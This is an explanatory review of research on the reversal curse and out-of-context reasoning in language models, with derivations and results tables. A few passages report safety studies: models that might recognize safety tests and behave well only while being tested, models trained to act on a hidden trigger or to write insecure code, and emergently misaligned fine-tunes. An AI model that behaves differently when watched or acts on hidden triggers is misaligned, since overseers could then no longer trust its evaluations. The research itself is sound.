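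This test is weaker evidence than the fine-tuning, because outsiders don't know in which order GPT-4's training text gave these facts. The two percentages also aren't directly comparable, because the 33% covers only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent, and it counts a success if any of ten attempts was right. GPT-4's training may also have taught it to avoid questions about private individuals, but Llama models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

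*Physics of Language Models* (2023) describes the same failure as *The Reversal Curse*, with near-zero accuracy even when a question supplied all of a person's details and asked only for the first name. In one of its examples, GPT-4 gets around the problem by reasoning step by step to answer a reversed question about the Bible. In the online discussion of their result, Berglund and colleagues suggested that the curse matters little in practice, because many facts appear in both orders in training text. It should matter most for rarely mentioned facts, which may appear in only one order.

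### Whether "B is A" follows from "A is B"

The slogan is too broad if taken literally. "Alice likes Bob" does not imply "Bob likes Alice", and a model that reversed every sentence in its training data would learn many falsehoods. Berglund and colleagues also concede that language models learn to predict what people would write, not what is true. They reply that people often state a fact in both orders, so a good learner that sees one order should at least consider the other more likely.

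*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) removes most of the difficulty with a tighter definition. Given a relation $R$ and its inverse $R^{-1}$, such as "is the parent of" and "is the child of", a model has the curse if it handles $a\,R\,b$ well but struggles with $b\,R^{-1}a$. Under this definition, "Alice likes Bob" has a valid reverse, "Bob is liked by Alice". The invented celebrities also meet the definition, because each description is meant to fit exactly one person.

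The objection still matters for proposed fixes, because a model might pass a reversal test by treating every relation as symmetric. In *The Factorization Curse*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) checked for this with chains of three entities, where $A$ points to $B$ and $B$ points to $C$. A model that ignores direction can't tell whether to answer $A$ or $C$ to a question about $B$. One model, trained on extra text with the entities in reverse order, chose the wrong one 44% of the time. When markers set off the reversed text, it made no such errors. So models can learn valid inverses without confusing the two directions, but training on unmarked reversed text can cause that confusion.

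### Why training raises one weight and not its mirror

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, analyzed the effect in a model simple enough for exact mathematics. It reads one token $x$ and predicts the next token $y$. Every token is a fixed vector of length $d$, and the parameters form a single matrix $\Theta$. The logit of $y$, meaning its score before softmax, is

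$$\ell(y \mid x) = x^\top \Theta\, y$$

For a training pair $(x, y)$, one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the matrix by

$$\Delta\Theta = \eta\, x \left( y - \sum_{v} p(v \mid x)\, v \right)^{\top}$$

where $p(v \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to $v$ after $x$, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The formula is easiest to read when the vectors are one-hot, which means that token number $i$ has a 1 in place $i$ and zeros elsewhere. If $x$ is token $i$ and $y$ is token $j$, the logit $x^\top \Theta\, y$ is just the entry $\Theta_{ij}$. Rows then stand for the token the model reads and columns for the token it predicts. The update changes row $i$ only. It raises $\Theta_{ij}$ by $\eta\,(1 - p(y \mid x))$ and lowers every other entry in that row a little. The reverse question asks the model to read $y$ and predict $x$, which depends on $\Theta_{ji}$ and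 the rest of row $j$. Nothing in row $j$ has changed.

Suppose the vocabulary contains only "Alice" (token 1) and "Bob" (token 2), all entries of $\Theta$ start at 0, and $\eta = 1$. The only training example is "Alice" followed by "Bob". At the start both tokens have probability 0.5, so the first step raises $\Theta_{12}$ to 0.5 and lowers $\Theta_{11}$ to −0.5. The probability of "Bob" after "Alice" is now

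$$\frac{e^{0.5}}{e^{0.5} + e^{-0.5}} \approx 0.73$$

The second step is smaller, because the error has shrunk to 0.27. It gives

$$\Theta \approx \begin{pmatrix} -0.77 & 0.77 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and a probability of 0.82. After ten steps the probability is 0.95. The row for "Bob" still contains only zeros, so the probability of "Alice" after "Bob" is still 0.5, which is a pure guess.

Real embeddings are not one-hot, so Zhu and colleagues proved their results for random vectors, which are almost at right angles to each other in many dimensions. One training step on $(x, y)$ therefore has only a small effect on the reverse logit. The change is proportional to $y^\top x$, which is typically around 0.03 when the dimension $d$ is 1,000.

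Their setup also gave the model a fair chance to learn the general rule, since it trained on every other pair in both orders and only the test pair in one. Their first theorem compares the training loss $L$ with the loss on the reversed test pair, $L^{\text{rev}}$. For any small $\epsilon$, if $d$ is large enough and the initial weights are small, then with high probability

$$\frac{L^{\text{rev}}(t)}{L^{\text{rev}}(0)} \ge \left( \frac{L(t)}{L(0)} \right)^{\epsilon}$$

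at every time $t$ in training. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, for instance, training can cut the loss to a thousandth of its initial value while the reversal loss keeps at least 93% of its own. A second theorem shows that the training loss can become as small as one likes while the reversed answer stays below twice the probability of a random guess.

A third theorem extends the result to a one-layer Transformer and three-token sentences (an entity, a relation and another entity). The probability of trained sentences approaches 1, while that of their untrained reversals never rises above chance. The failure on reversals is less surprising given that the simplified Transformer's prediction depends only on the first entity and not on the relation, so the model cannot express a rule about inverse relations.

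The team therefore also trained an ordinary 24-layer model on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in one order. It never did better than chance at reversing the 60 one-way pairs. As predicted, the weights were large for every trained direction and near zero for the untrained ones. Developers could force the weights to be symmetric, but then a model that learned "John is tall" would also learn "tall is John".

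### Three accounts of the cause

The asymmetry explains the reversal curse in a small model. Researchers disagree about what causes it in a large one. The proposed causes are the training objective, the way models store facts, and the way they represent the entities in those facts.

Kitouni and colleagues blame the objective. By the chain rule of probability, one can write the probability of a two-token text in two ways:

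$$p(x_1, x_2) = p(x_1)\,p(x_2 \mid x_1) = p(x_2)\,p(x_1 \mid x_2)$$

The two factorizations are equal for any true distribution, but left-to-right training fits only the one on the left. A network can fit it perfectly and still estimate $p(x_1 \mid x_2)$ poorly, because training never tests that estimate. A text of $D$ tokens has $D!$ such factorizations, and ordinary training uses only one. On this view, the reversal curse comes from training on a single factorization more than from a failure of logic.

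The storage account starts from evidence that the feedforward layers work like a lookup table, in which a pattern for the subject (the key) retrieves information about it (the value). Berglund and colleagues sketch how this could produce the curse. In their sketch, training on "A is B" adds information about B to the model's representation of A, but it doesn't add information about A to the representation of B, because the gradient only improves the prediction at hand. Studies of model editing, in which researchers write a new fact directly into the weights, are consistent with this account. According to *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025), such methods generalize better than simple fine-tuning, but all of them have the reversal curse.

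Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, found that models can reverse a fact in a multiple-choice question that mentions both A and B. They attribute the usual failure to a bias in how models recall facts. The same pattern would appear if models stored facts in a lookup table, because a model that sees A among the options could look it up in the trained direction and check whether the result is B.

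Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, look for a deeper cause. In cognitive science, the binding problem is how a brain or network combines separate pieces of information into one object. Wang and Sun suspect that a Transformer represents Mary Stone one way when it reads her name and another way when it is about to produce her name. If nothing connects the two representations, "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" and "Mary Stone's husband is Tom Smith" concern different objects inside the model, and it can't learn that one sentence implies the other.

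They propose a second difficulty, which they call entanglement. A model builds its representations of two people, $a$ and $b$, from hidden activations $\alpha$ and $\beta$. In a simplified layer, a training step that involves both people changes $a$ by

$$\Delta a = -\eta \lVert \alpha \rVert^2 \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} - \eta\,(\alpha^\top \beta)\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial b}$$

The first term is the intended correction, and the second is a correction meant for $b$ that grows with the overlap between the activations. Two people who share a surname are likely to have overlapping activations, so learning about one disturbs what the model stores about the other.

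The accounts partly overlap, but they differ on what should cure the curse.

| Account | What should make reversal work | What should not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | A task in which the model must predict all of A from B | A larger model, or more text in the original order |
| Storage of facts | A second entry that B retrieves | A stronger entry for A |
| Binding | One representation of an entity, whether the model reads or predicts its name | A deeper model, which should suffer more from entanglement |

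Researchers disagree most sharply over whether a left-to-right model can ever answer a reversed question without training on that reversal. *Physics of Language Models* concludes that it can't, but Wang and Sun found that it can under special conditions. They gave every person and relation its own token, trained standard Transformers on many facts in both orders, and tested them on the reversals of facts they had seen in only one order. The models scored between 0.81 and 0.98 in mean reciprocal rank, a measure that is 1 when the right answer always comes first and 0.5 when it always comes second. When Wang and Sun replaced the single tokens with two-token names, such as a first name and a surname, accuracy on reversals fell to 0.0%.

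The success with single tokens seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues, whose 24-layer model also had one token per entity. Wang and Sun used far more data, with at least 2,500 entities for learning the rule, and trained for up to three million steps. They also let the embeddings change, whereas the theorem for the simple matrix model holds them fixed. The results show that the theorems apply under particular conditions rather than to all left-to-right models, though not which of these differences matters.

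Wang and Sun then changed the design to test their account. They had the model predict its internal representation of the second person instead of the tokens of the name, which forces the two representations to match. The model could now reverse facts even with two-token names. As they expected, performance fell in deeper models and when more people shared a name. When 20 people shared each first name or surname, the performance of some deep models dropped almost to zero. A special memory layer that keeps similar names apart recovered much of the loss, but adding this layer to a standard Transformer did not help.

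This is good evidence that binding matters in Wang and Sun's artificial data. It is weaker evidence about ordinary language models, because Wang and Sun had to tell the system where each name ended and rely on every name having exactly one owner.

### Training on reversed text

The most direct cure is to show the model its training text backwards as well as forwards. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, tried several ways of doing this. Reversing every word turns "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary". Another method reverses the sentence but keeps each name intact, and a third cuts the text into random segments and reverses only their order. In an artificial task with made-up names, the results depended heavily on the length of the names:

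| Training text | Names of 2 words | 3 words | 5 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Plus every word reversed | 95.8% | 16.9% | 2.0% |
| Plus reversed text with names intact | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Plus reversed segments of up to 3 words | 100% | 100% | 79.2% |

The factorization account explains this pattern. To answer a reversed question, the model must produce the whole name in its normal order after reading the description. Reversing the training text in larger pieces trains the model to do this, while reversing it word by word does not.

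On the fictional celebrities created by Berglund and colleagues, random-segment reversal raised the reverse accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model from 0% to 99% for name-first facts and from 4% to 70% for description-first facts. The gains on real-world facts were much smaller. In a 1.4-billion-parameter model pretrained partly on reversed text, accuracy at naming a celebrity when given their parent rose from 0.9% to 3.6%.

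Training in both directions reduced other abilities only slightly. A model trained on half the data in both directions averaged 48.8% on standard benchmarks, compared with 49.4% for a model trained with the same amount of computation on all the data in the normal direction. A model trained on the same half in only the normal direction scored 47.5%.

Commenters on the original result disagreed about what the success of training on reversed text would prove. One argued that such training obviously works because it just adds "B is A" to the data, and that it leaves unanswered the interesting question of why the model doesn't infer the reverse. Another replied that nobody knows how people learn facts, and that human brains might also rehearse them in several orders, in which case reversed training would not be a cheat. Either way, changing the order of the training text changes the result, which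 confirms that the order is a cause of the failure.

### Masked training

Other models learn through masked training, in which the software hides some tokens and the model predicts them from the text on both sides. A masked diffusion model generates text this way, starting with only blanks and filling them in over several rounds.

Kitouni and colleagues argued that hiding a fixed share of the tokens during training, often 15%, should not be enough to fix the reversal curse. A long name is rarely hidden completely, so the model can usually guess the missing part from the rest. They expected that hiding a different share each time, anywhere from none to all, would work better. In their retrieval test, the left-to-right model scored 100% forwards and 0% backwards. Training with a fixed share hidden gave 21% forwards and 22% backwards, and training with a variable share gave 100% in both directions.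 On the harder task of naming an invented person from a birth date, training with a variable share gave 68%, compared with 0% for left-to-right training.

Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) noticed a gap in this explanation in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*. Masking "A is B" during training can produce "___ is B", where the model must predict A from a B on its right. The reversed question, "B is ___", has B on the left, so learning to fill in the first blank need not help the model fill in the second.

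Their answer is that both use the same stored number. In a one-layer model, token B at position $j$ adds the following amount to the score of A at a blank in position $i$:

$$\alpha_{ij}\, Y_{A,B}$$

Here $Y_{A,B}$ is the strength of the stored link from B to A, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight from the blank to B. Many current models use relative position encodings, which affect attention but not the values that attention retrieves. In these models, $Y_{A,B}$ is the same wherever B appears. Training on "___ is B" raises $Y_{A,B}$, which also makes the model more likely to complete "B is ___" with A, as long as the blank still attends to B.

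This fits the asymmetry Zhu and colleagues found. Left-to-right training on "A is B" strengthens only the link from A to B. Masked training sometimes hides A, so it also strengthens the link from B to A.

The theory also implies that the choice of position encoding should matter. Jeon and colleagues tested this on sequences of ten tokens, training in the forward order only. Accuracy on reversals was 11.5% with learned absolute positions, which alter the stored values; 43.1% with RoPE, the most common relative encoding; and 99.8% with ALiBi, which adds a distance term to the attention scores. A left-to-right model scored zero. In LLaDA, a large masked diffusion model, the probability of the reversed answer rose during forward-only training but stayed below that of the forward answer. The theory does not cover how a model learns that "parent" and "child" are inverses.

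### Two entries instead of one fact

A model that answers in both directions may store one fact that it can use either way, or a separate entry for each direction. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tried to find out which. They studied BERT, an older model that learns by filling in blanks, Gemma 3, a left-to-right model, and small models that they trained from scratch. Gemma's training examples put a copy of the sentence with blanks before the complete sentence, so that it could practice filling in the blanks while still predicting from left to right.

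In their first test, the researchers never hid the source during training. The source is the entity that comes first in the training sentence, A in "A is B", and a reversed question asks for it. Because it was never hidden, the model never had to work it out from the rest of the sentence. On invented celebrities, accuracy on reversals fell from 86.4% to 0% for BERT and from 45.0% to 0% for Gemma. It also fell to 0% on the two other datasets where the researchers could run the test. Seeing both sides of a sentence is therefore not enough, and these models needed practice at predicting the source.

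Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the feedforward layers' activations for a fact with those for its reverse. If the model stored both as a single two-way fact, the activations should be close together, but they were far apart. A fixed shift might still have linked them, just as the step from "king" to "queen" resembles the step from "man" to "woman". To test this, the team took the difference between the activations in each pair and trained a linear classifier to distinguish pairs made of a fact and its reverse from pairs of separate facts. In Gemma, the classifier did no better than chance when the separate facts were unrelated. In BERT, it mostly failed when they had the same source.

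Both results favor the storage account, in which a successful fix adds a second entry. But the evidence is indirect, because a linear classifier would miss a more complicated link between the two directions. Jeon and colleagues describe shared storage that lets the link from B to A work in different positions. This is consistent with the finding, because the link from A to B is still a separate number.

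### The identity bridge

Reversed text and masking both give the model practice at predicting A from B. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model without this practice. They kept ordinary left-to-right training and added sentences that carry no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". They call these sentences an identity bridge.

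In the matrix model of Zhu and colleagues, such sentences would not help, because training on "Bob" followed by "Bob" raises $\Theta_{22}$ and lowers the entry needed for the reversal. But in a Transformer, the corresponding matrix is a product of two smaller matrices that training adjusts separately. Gradient descent on such a product tends toward solutions with a small nuclear norm (the sum of the matrix's singular values), which favors simple, repetitive patterns.

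A simplified case with one couple shows why this matters. As before, rows stand for the token the model reads and columns for the token it predicts, with Alice first. Let $z$ be the entry for predicting Alice from Bob, and suppose training fixes the other entries at the values shown:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ z & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{without the bridge,} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ z & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{with it}$$

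The nuclear norm of the left matrix is $1 + |z|$, which is smallest at $z = 0$, so the reverse link stays empty. The norm of the right matrix is about 2.24 at $z = 0$ but 2 at $z = 1$, where all four entries are equal. The simplest matrix that fits the data therefore includes the reverse link, although no sentence stated it. The model then answers "Alice" or "Bob" depending on the relation word. Ma and colleagues proved the general version for a one-layer Transformer, assuming that opposite relations such as "husband" and "wife" have opposite vectors.

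They then fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on 100 invented couples. Accuracy on reversed questions rose from zero to about 50%, with similar results for parents and children. The method needed more care than the theory suggests. Training on "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work at all. The successful version used "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeated each forward fact six times. The model learns from these sentences that "Alice's husband" is Bob and that the wife of "Alice's husband" is Alice, and it must combine the two to infer that Bob's wife is Alice. This is out-of-context reasoning, which means drawing a conclusion from facts seen only in training.

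The model also learned a bad shortcut from these sentences. Early in training, it nearly always answered with the name in the question, saying for example that Bob's wife was Bob. The copying faded within the first 200 steps and then slowly returned, which may be why accuracy stopped rising at about half.

Weight decay, which pushes a model toward a small nuclear norm, strongly affected accuracy, with 12% at a low setting, 55% at the best one and 33% at the highest. The length of the names mattered even more. Accuracy was close to 100% when each "name" was a one-token number, about 50% for two-token names and 10% for three-token names. Wang and Sun saw the same contrast between single tokens and longer names. The reason may be, on their account, that a model has to assemble a longer name from parts before it can attach a fact to the person. The theorem about the identity bridge treats every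 name as a single token, so it can't explain the drop.

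## Out-of-context reasoning from facts seen only in training

The identity bridge is one example of out-of-context reasoning. In 2023, almost the same team that described the reversal curse built a test for this ability. To their surprise, some models passed part of it.

### Acting on a description

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) were worried that a model might one day recognize a safety test from papers and code in its training text, and behave well only while the test lasts. To study a small part of that ability, they invented seven chatbots and wrote a short description of each. Pangolin answers in German, Raccoon replies to an adjective with its opposite, and Aardvark replies to the name of a country with its calling code. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on the descriptions, with no examples of these chatbots at work. Then they gave it a chatbot's name and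 a question, and checked whether it answered as that chatbot would. For example, they tested whether it would answer "What's the weather like today?" in German as Pangolin, when the prompt didn't mention German.

In their first attempt, Berglund and colleagues trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 300 identical copies of each description. It scored at most 6% across the seven tasks, compared with 2% before fine-tuning, and they attributed the difference to noise in the grading. They then had ChatGPT reword each description in 300 ways, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and accuracy rose to 17%. Replacing only a tenth of the copies with paraphrases was enough to beat the baseline. In some runs they also added three extra chatbots with both descriptions and examples, to teach the model that a description predicts behavior. Paraphrasing worked without these examples, which had no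 effect on their own. The team did not explain why paraphrasing mattered. A plausible reason is that a model can learn identical sentences as a single string of words, whereas rewordings have only their meaning in common.

Larger models did better in both the GPT-3 and LLaMA families, with several prompts and on a second set of tasks. Even the smallest models learned to recite the descriptions when asked, but they were worse than larger models at acting on them, partly because small models are also worse at these tasks when the description is in the prompt.

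In a harder version, the prompt mentioned only "Latent's AI assistant", and a separate training document said that the company Latent had released Pangolin. The best model scored 9%. But with one prompt, GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time, which is hard to explain unless they combined the two documents.

The last experiment used reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model wrote film reviews in reply to an English prompt, and each review $y$ earned the reward

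$$R(y) = \text{sentiment}(y) + 10 \cdot \text{German}(y)$$

where the first term runs from 0 to 1 and the second is 1 for a reply in German and 0 otherwise. A control model that had never read about Pangolin learned to write cheerful reviews, never discovered the bonus, and leveled off at a reward of 0.94. A model that had read the descriptions was answering in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps, and its reward reached 9.16.

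### Inferring a fact that no document states

The descriptions of Pangolin stated the important fact outright, but *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether models could infer a fact that no training example stated. The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and a city identified only as "City 50337", for example that Sydney is 16,900 km away. All the known cities were at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, so that no single example revealed it, and the team added noise so that the distances wouldn't match memorized ones. Together, the distances implied that City 50337 was Paris. Across five hidden cities, the fine-tuned models named the right one 56% of the time. They also assigned a 57% probability to the right local food when the other options came from neighboring countries.

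The same method worked, less reliably, on more abstract facts:

- **Functions.** The models saw inputs and outputs of 19 arithmetic functions with random names. They could then write most of the simple ones as Python code, but they struggled with more complex formulas. As a baseline, the team asked for each function under the other functions' names, which gives the right answer at most about one time in 19.
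- **Coins.** The models saw the results of individual coin flips. Telling a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time takes at least 122 flips at 90% confidence. The models rarely stated the bias correctly, but the probabilities they gave to the possible answers revealed which coin they had trained on in 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.
- **Unnamed functions.** Each training run mixed two functions and gave neither a name. The models identified the pair more often than the baseline, though still poorly.

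The models could also work backwards from a function's output to its input, although they had been trained only in the other direction. This seems to contradict the reversal curse. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that a model already learned how to invert functions during pretraining, so it only has to identify the function. Pretraining doesn't link an invented name to an invented description.

When GPT-3.5 was given up to 200 of the training examples in its prompt and had to answer without writing out any reasoning, it did worse than the fine-tuned models on every task and essentially failed on cities, coins and a logic puzzle. The fine-tuned models probably worked out the hidden fact gradually during training, since a model that can't infer it from examples in its prompt is unlikely to infer it by recalling them.

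### Models that describe their trained habits

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models to have a habit and then asked them about it. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes the three settings. One model learned to prefer a 50% chance of a large reward to a smaller certain one, another learned to write code with security holes, and a third played a game in which it had to get the other person to say a word, such as "ring", without using the word itself. The training examples showed the habit but never described it. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the first model answered "Risk-seeking" when asked how it chose between lotteries. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reports that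 the second responded "The code I write is insecure".

Bozoukov and colleagues repeated the tests on open models from Google and Alibaba. The models described their habit correctly in all the answers about risk, over 80% of those about code, and 56% to 72% of those about the word game. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* summarizes a related experiment, in which researchers trained GPT-4o to make choices using randomly chosen weights for different attributes, and it could then report the weights accurately. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 into harmful behavior and back out of it. They report in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* that the models rated themselves as more harmful in the harmful state than before or after it.

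These results don't mean that a model generally knows how it behaves. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models and model variants to predict their own behavior on nine evaluations, covering faults such as giving up a correct answer when a user objects. The correlation between prediction and behavior was 0.04 when the models had only a description of the situation and 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. It was 0.28 when the same question was about "capable AI agents in general", so the models were apparently using what they knew about AI assistants as a group. They also described themselves more favorably than they described AI agents in general.

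The two sets of findings are compatible because Betley and colleagues asked models about one strong habit that narrow training had just added, while Blandfort and Pawar asked about many ordinary tendencies. Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behavior. The models then predicted the recorded behavior better, but the fine-tuning also changed that behavior, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it.

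### The association account

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that a single mechanism produces both correct and false conclusions. If a model learns in training that several invented people live in Paris and speak French, and then learns only that Raul lives in Paris, it will infer that Raul speaks French. But if the invented people from one country all program in Java, the model will also infer that a new person from that country programs in Java.

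To test this, they paired five facts with five implications. The training data included the fact for every person but the implication for only 20% of them, and they tested the model on the missing implications. The score is the average rank of the right answer among ten candidates, where 0 means the model always ranked it first.

| Model | City and its real language | City and a wrong language | Country and programming language | Profession and color | Sport and music |
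|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

A model that knew only that the answer was a color, for example, and guessed among the five colors would average 2. The models clearly learned most of the invented links between sport and music, but several of the other scores are close to or below what guessing would give. The wrong languages were probably harder to learn because the models already knew the right ones.

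To find the cause, Huang and colleagues studied the same task in a Transformer with one layer and a simplified form of attention. The model receives a subject $s$ (a person) and a relation $r$ ("lives in" or "speaks"). If attention to both is fixed and equal, the score of an answer $a$ is

$$f(a \mid s, r) = W(a, s) + W(a, r), \qquad W = W_O W_V^\top$$

The value matrix $W_V$ extracts information from a position, and the output matrix $W_O$ turns it into a contribution to the prediction. Real Transformers keep these matrices separate, but theorists often replace them with a single matrix $W$ because both versions can represent the same functions. Huang and colleagues trained both versions on 80 people in 20 groups of four. In each group, the training data included the implication for only one person. Both versions learned the training data perfectly, but only the version with separate matrices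 got the missing implications right.

The two versions differ in which solution gradient descent finds. Many matrices fit the training data, and training favors a small one, but the measure of size depends on the version. For a single matrix it is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For separate matrices it is the nuclear norm, because

$$\lVert W \rVert_* = \min_{W_O W_V^\top = W} \tfrac{1}{2}\left( \lVert W_O \rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_V \rVert_F^2 \right)$$

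so keeping both factors small keeps the nuclear norm of their product small. A simplified case has two people, Alice and Raul, as rows and two answers, "Paris" and "French", as columns:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & z \end{pmatrix}$$

Training fixes every entry except $z$, the link between Raul and French. The sum of the squared entries is $3 + z^2$, which is smallest at $z = 0$, so the single matrix learns nothing about Raul's language. The nuclear norm is smallest at $z = 1$, which makes Raul's row the same as Alice's. The same arithmetic explains the identity bridge.

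For the full task, Huang and colleagues proved a lower bound on the margin, which is the gap between the score of the right implication and that of any wrong answer. If training has pushed every margin in the training data to at least 1, then with separate matrices the margin for a missing implication is at least

$$\min\left( \sqrt{m_{\text{train}} / m_{\text{test}}},\; 1 \right)$$

where $m_{\text{train}}$ and $m_{\text{test}}$ are the numbers of people in each group with and without a stated implication. If the training data state the implication for one person in five, the bound is 0.5. With a single matrix, the right implication scores no higher than the wrong ones. The bound is above zero even if each group has only one complete example, which fits the finding that four examples per group were enough for the large models. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the link is true.

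The result also weakens one explanation of the reversal curse, because Zhu and colleagues used a single combined matrix in their simplest model. But separate matrices alone don't solve the reversal curse, because Ma and colleagues also needed the extra bridge sentences. The proof for separate matrices also assumes fixed attention, whereas attention in a real model changes during training.

### The steering-vector account

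Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied the internals of a full-sized model, Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They fine-tuned it with LoRA, a common method that freezes the original weights and trains a small adapter beside them. For an input $x$, the adapter adds $BAx$ to a layer's output, where $A$ and $B$ are narrow matrices. In principle, it can add a different vector for every input.

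In practice, the adapter added nearly the same vector each time. The team recorded the vectors that a single-layer adapter added at 20 tokens of a training example and at 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost all 40 lay along a single line. The adapter was acting like a steering vector, which is a fixed direction added to a model's activations to shift the model's behavior in a predictable way.

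Wang and colleagues then extracted this direction and added it to the original model without the adapter. On the functions task, this produced out-of-context reasoning, though less reliably than the adapter did. Vectors trained from scratch matched or outperformed the adapters on risk, functions and locations. They compared the extracted vector for cautious choices with the model's vocabulary, and the closest tokens included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages. The vectors for functions and cities had no readable meaning of this kind.

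One proposed explanation is that the original model already represents concepts such as caution or Tokyo, and that many of its circuits use these representations. Fine-tuning would then only have to push the activations toward the right concept. This push would improve the answers in training and, because other circuits use the same concept, also change answers to questions that were not in the fine-tuning data.

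Bozoukov and colleagues found that single vectors also reproduced most of the self-descriptions in the insecure-code and word-game settings. Part of that result follows from their method. They used adapters of rank 1, in which $B$ is a single column $b$ and $A$ a single row $a^\top$, so that

$$BAx = (a^\top x)\, b$$

always points along $b$. The informative findings are that such a small adapter is enough, and that a vector of constant size works as well. The vectors for risk and for insecure code were almost at right angles. When the team used one vector with the other's questions, only 10–22% of the answers counted as self-aware, so the models don't seem to have a general direction for self-knowledge.

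Researchers disagree about whether these self-descriptions involve introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* takes the steering result as evidence that a model can partly detect its own internal state. A simpler reading is that a vector for risk makes the model choose risky options and also makes it say "risk" when asked, without the model observing itself. Blandfort and Pawar's control could help decide between these explanations. If the steered model also calls other AI agents risk-seeking, its answer isn't specifically about itself.

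### What the two accounts leave unexplained

| Result | Association | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|
| False links learned from a few examples | Explained | Not addressed |
| A hidden city or function | Not explained, since no example states the answer | Explained, with the vector added at the code name |
| Descriptions of trained habits | Not explained, for the same reason | Explained for risk, insecure code and the word game |
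| Seven chatbots with seven behaviors | Not explained, since models succeeded without examples | Would need a different vector for each name |
| The need for paraphrases | Not addressed | Not addressed |

Huang and colleagues' theory applies only if the training data give both the fact and the implication for at least one person. No document in the hidden-city task connects a code name to Paris, so the theory doesn't apply unless pretraining supplies the missing link. The steering account describes the trained model but doesn't explain why training finds a general concept when a narrower rule would also fit the examples. Repeated training runs also produced quite different vectors for the same function, and these differed from the obvious candidate, the activations for the real concept minus those for its code name. The tendency toward simple solutions that Huang and colleagues proposed might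 explain why training finds the general concept, but their proof covers only a one-layer model.

Betley and colleagues also trained models to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, and some of the models could report that they had such a trigger. Wang and colleagues could not reproduce this self-reporting with either adapters or vectors. Their models still learned to behave differently when the trigger was present, even with a constant vector. The vector seems to make the last position attend to the trigger if there is one.

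Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) provide a harder test for both accounts in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. They taught four models invented facts in separate documents, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked which city Russ's spouse was born in. The training data also included answers to the combined question for 450 other couples. The models could recall the separate facts and combined them well when they could write out the steps (a chain of thought). When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

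A Transformer must look up the spouse in an earlier layer than the birthplace, so the team suspected that the models stored the two facts in the wrong order. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order by chance, and accuracy should have been around 50%. Forcing the first fact into the early layers and the second into later ones didn't help, nor did training a middle layer to represent the spouse.

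The models succeeded when both facts appeared in the same document, and often when one of them came from pretraining. After learning that Kevin's favorite programming language is Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favorite language. The steering account fits this well because fine-tuning can point "Kevin's favorite language" toward Python, and existing circuits connect Python to its creator, but no such circuits exist for Hay. The association account also fits the failure because nobody else in the data is married to Hay, and the model therefore has no similar case to copy.

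### How many steps current models can chain

The newest models combine facts learned in pretraining much better than the models of 2023 did. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" and allowed no written reasoning. Greenblatt chose unrelated facts to make memorized answers unlikely. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step ones correctly, compared with 9.7% and 3.9% for GPT-4. No model did much better than chance on four-step questions. Gemini got its scores when the question was followed by a meaningless count from 1 to 300, which apparently gives the model more room to compute. Without this filler, it scored 46% and 18%.

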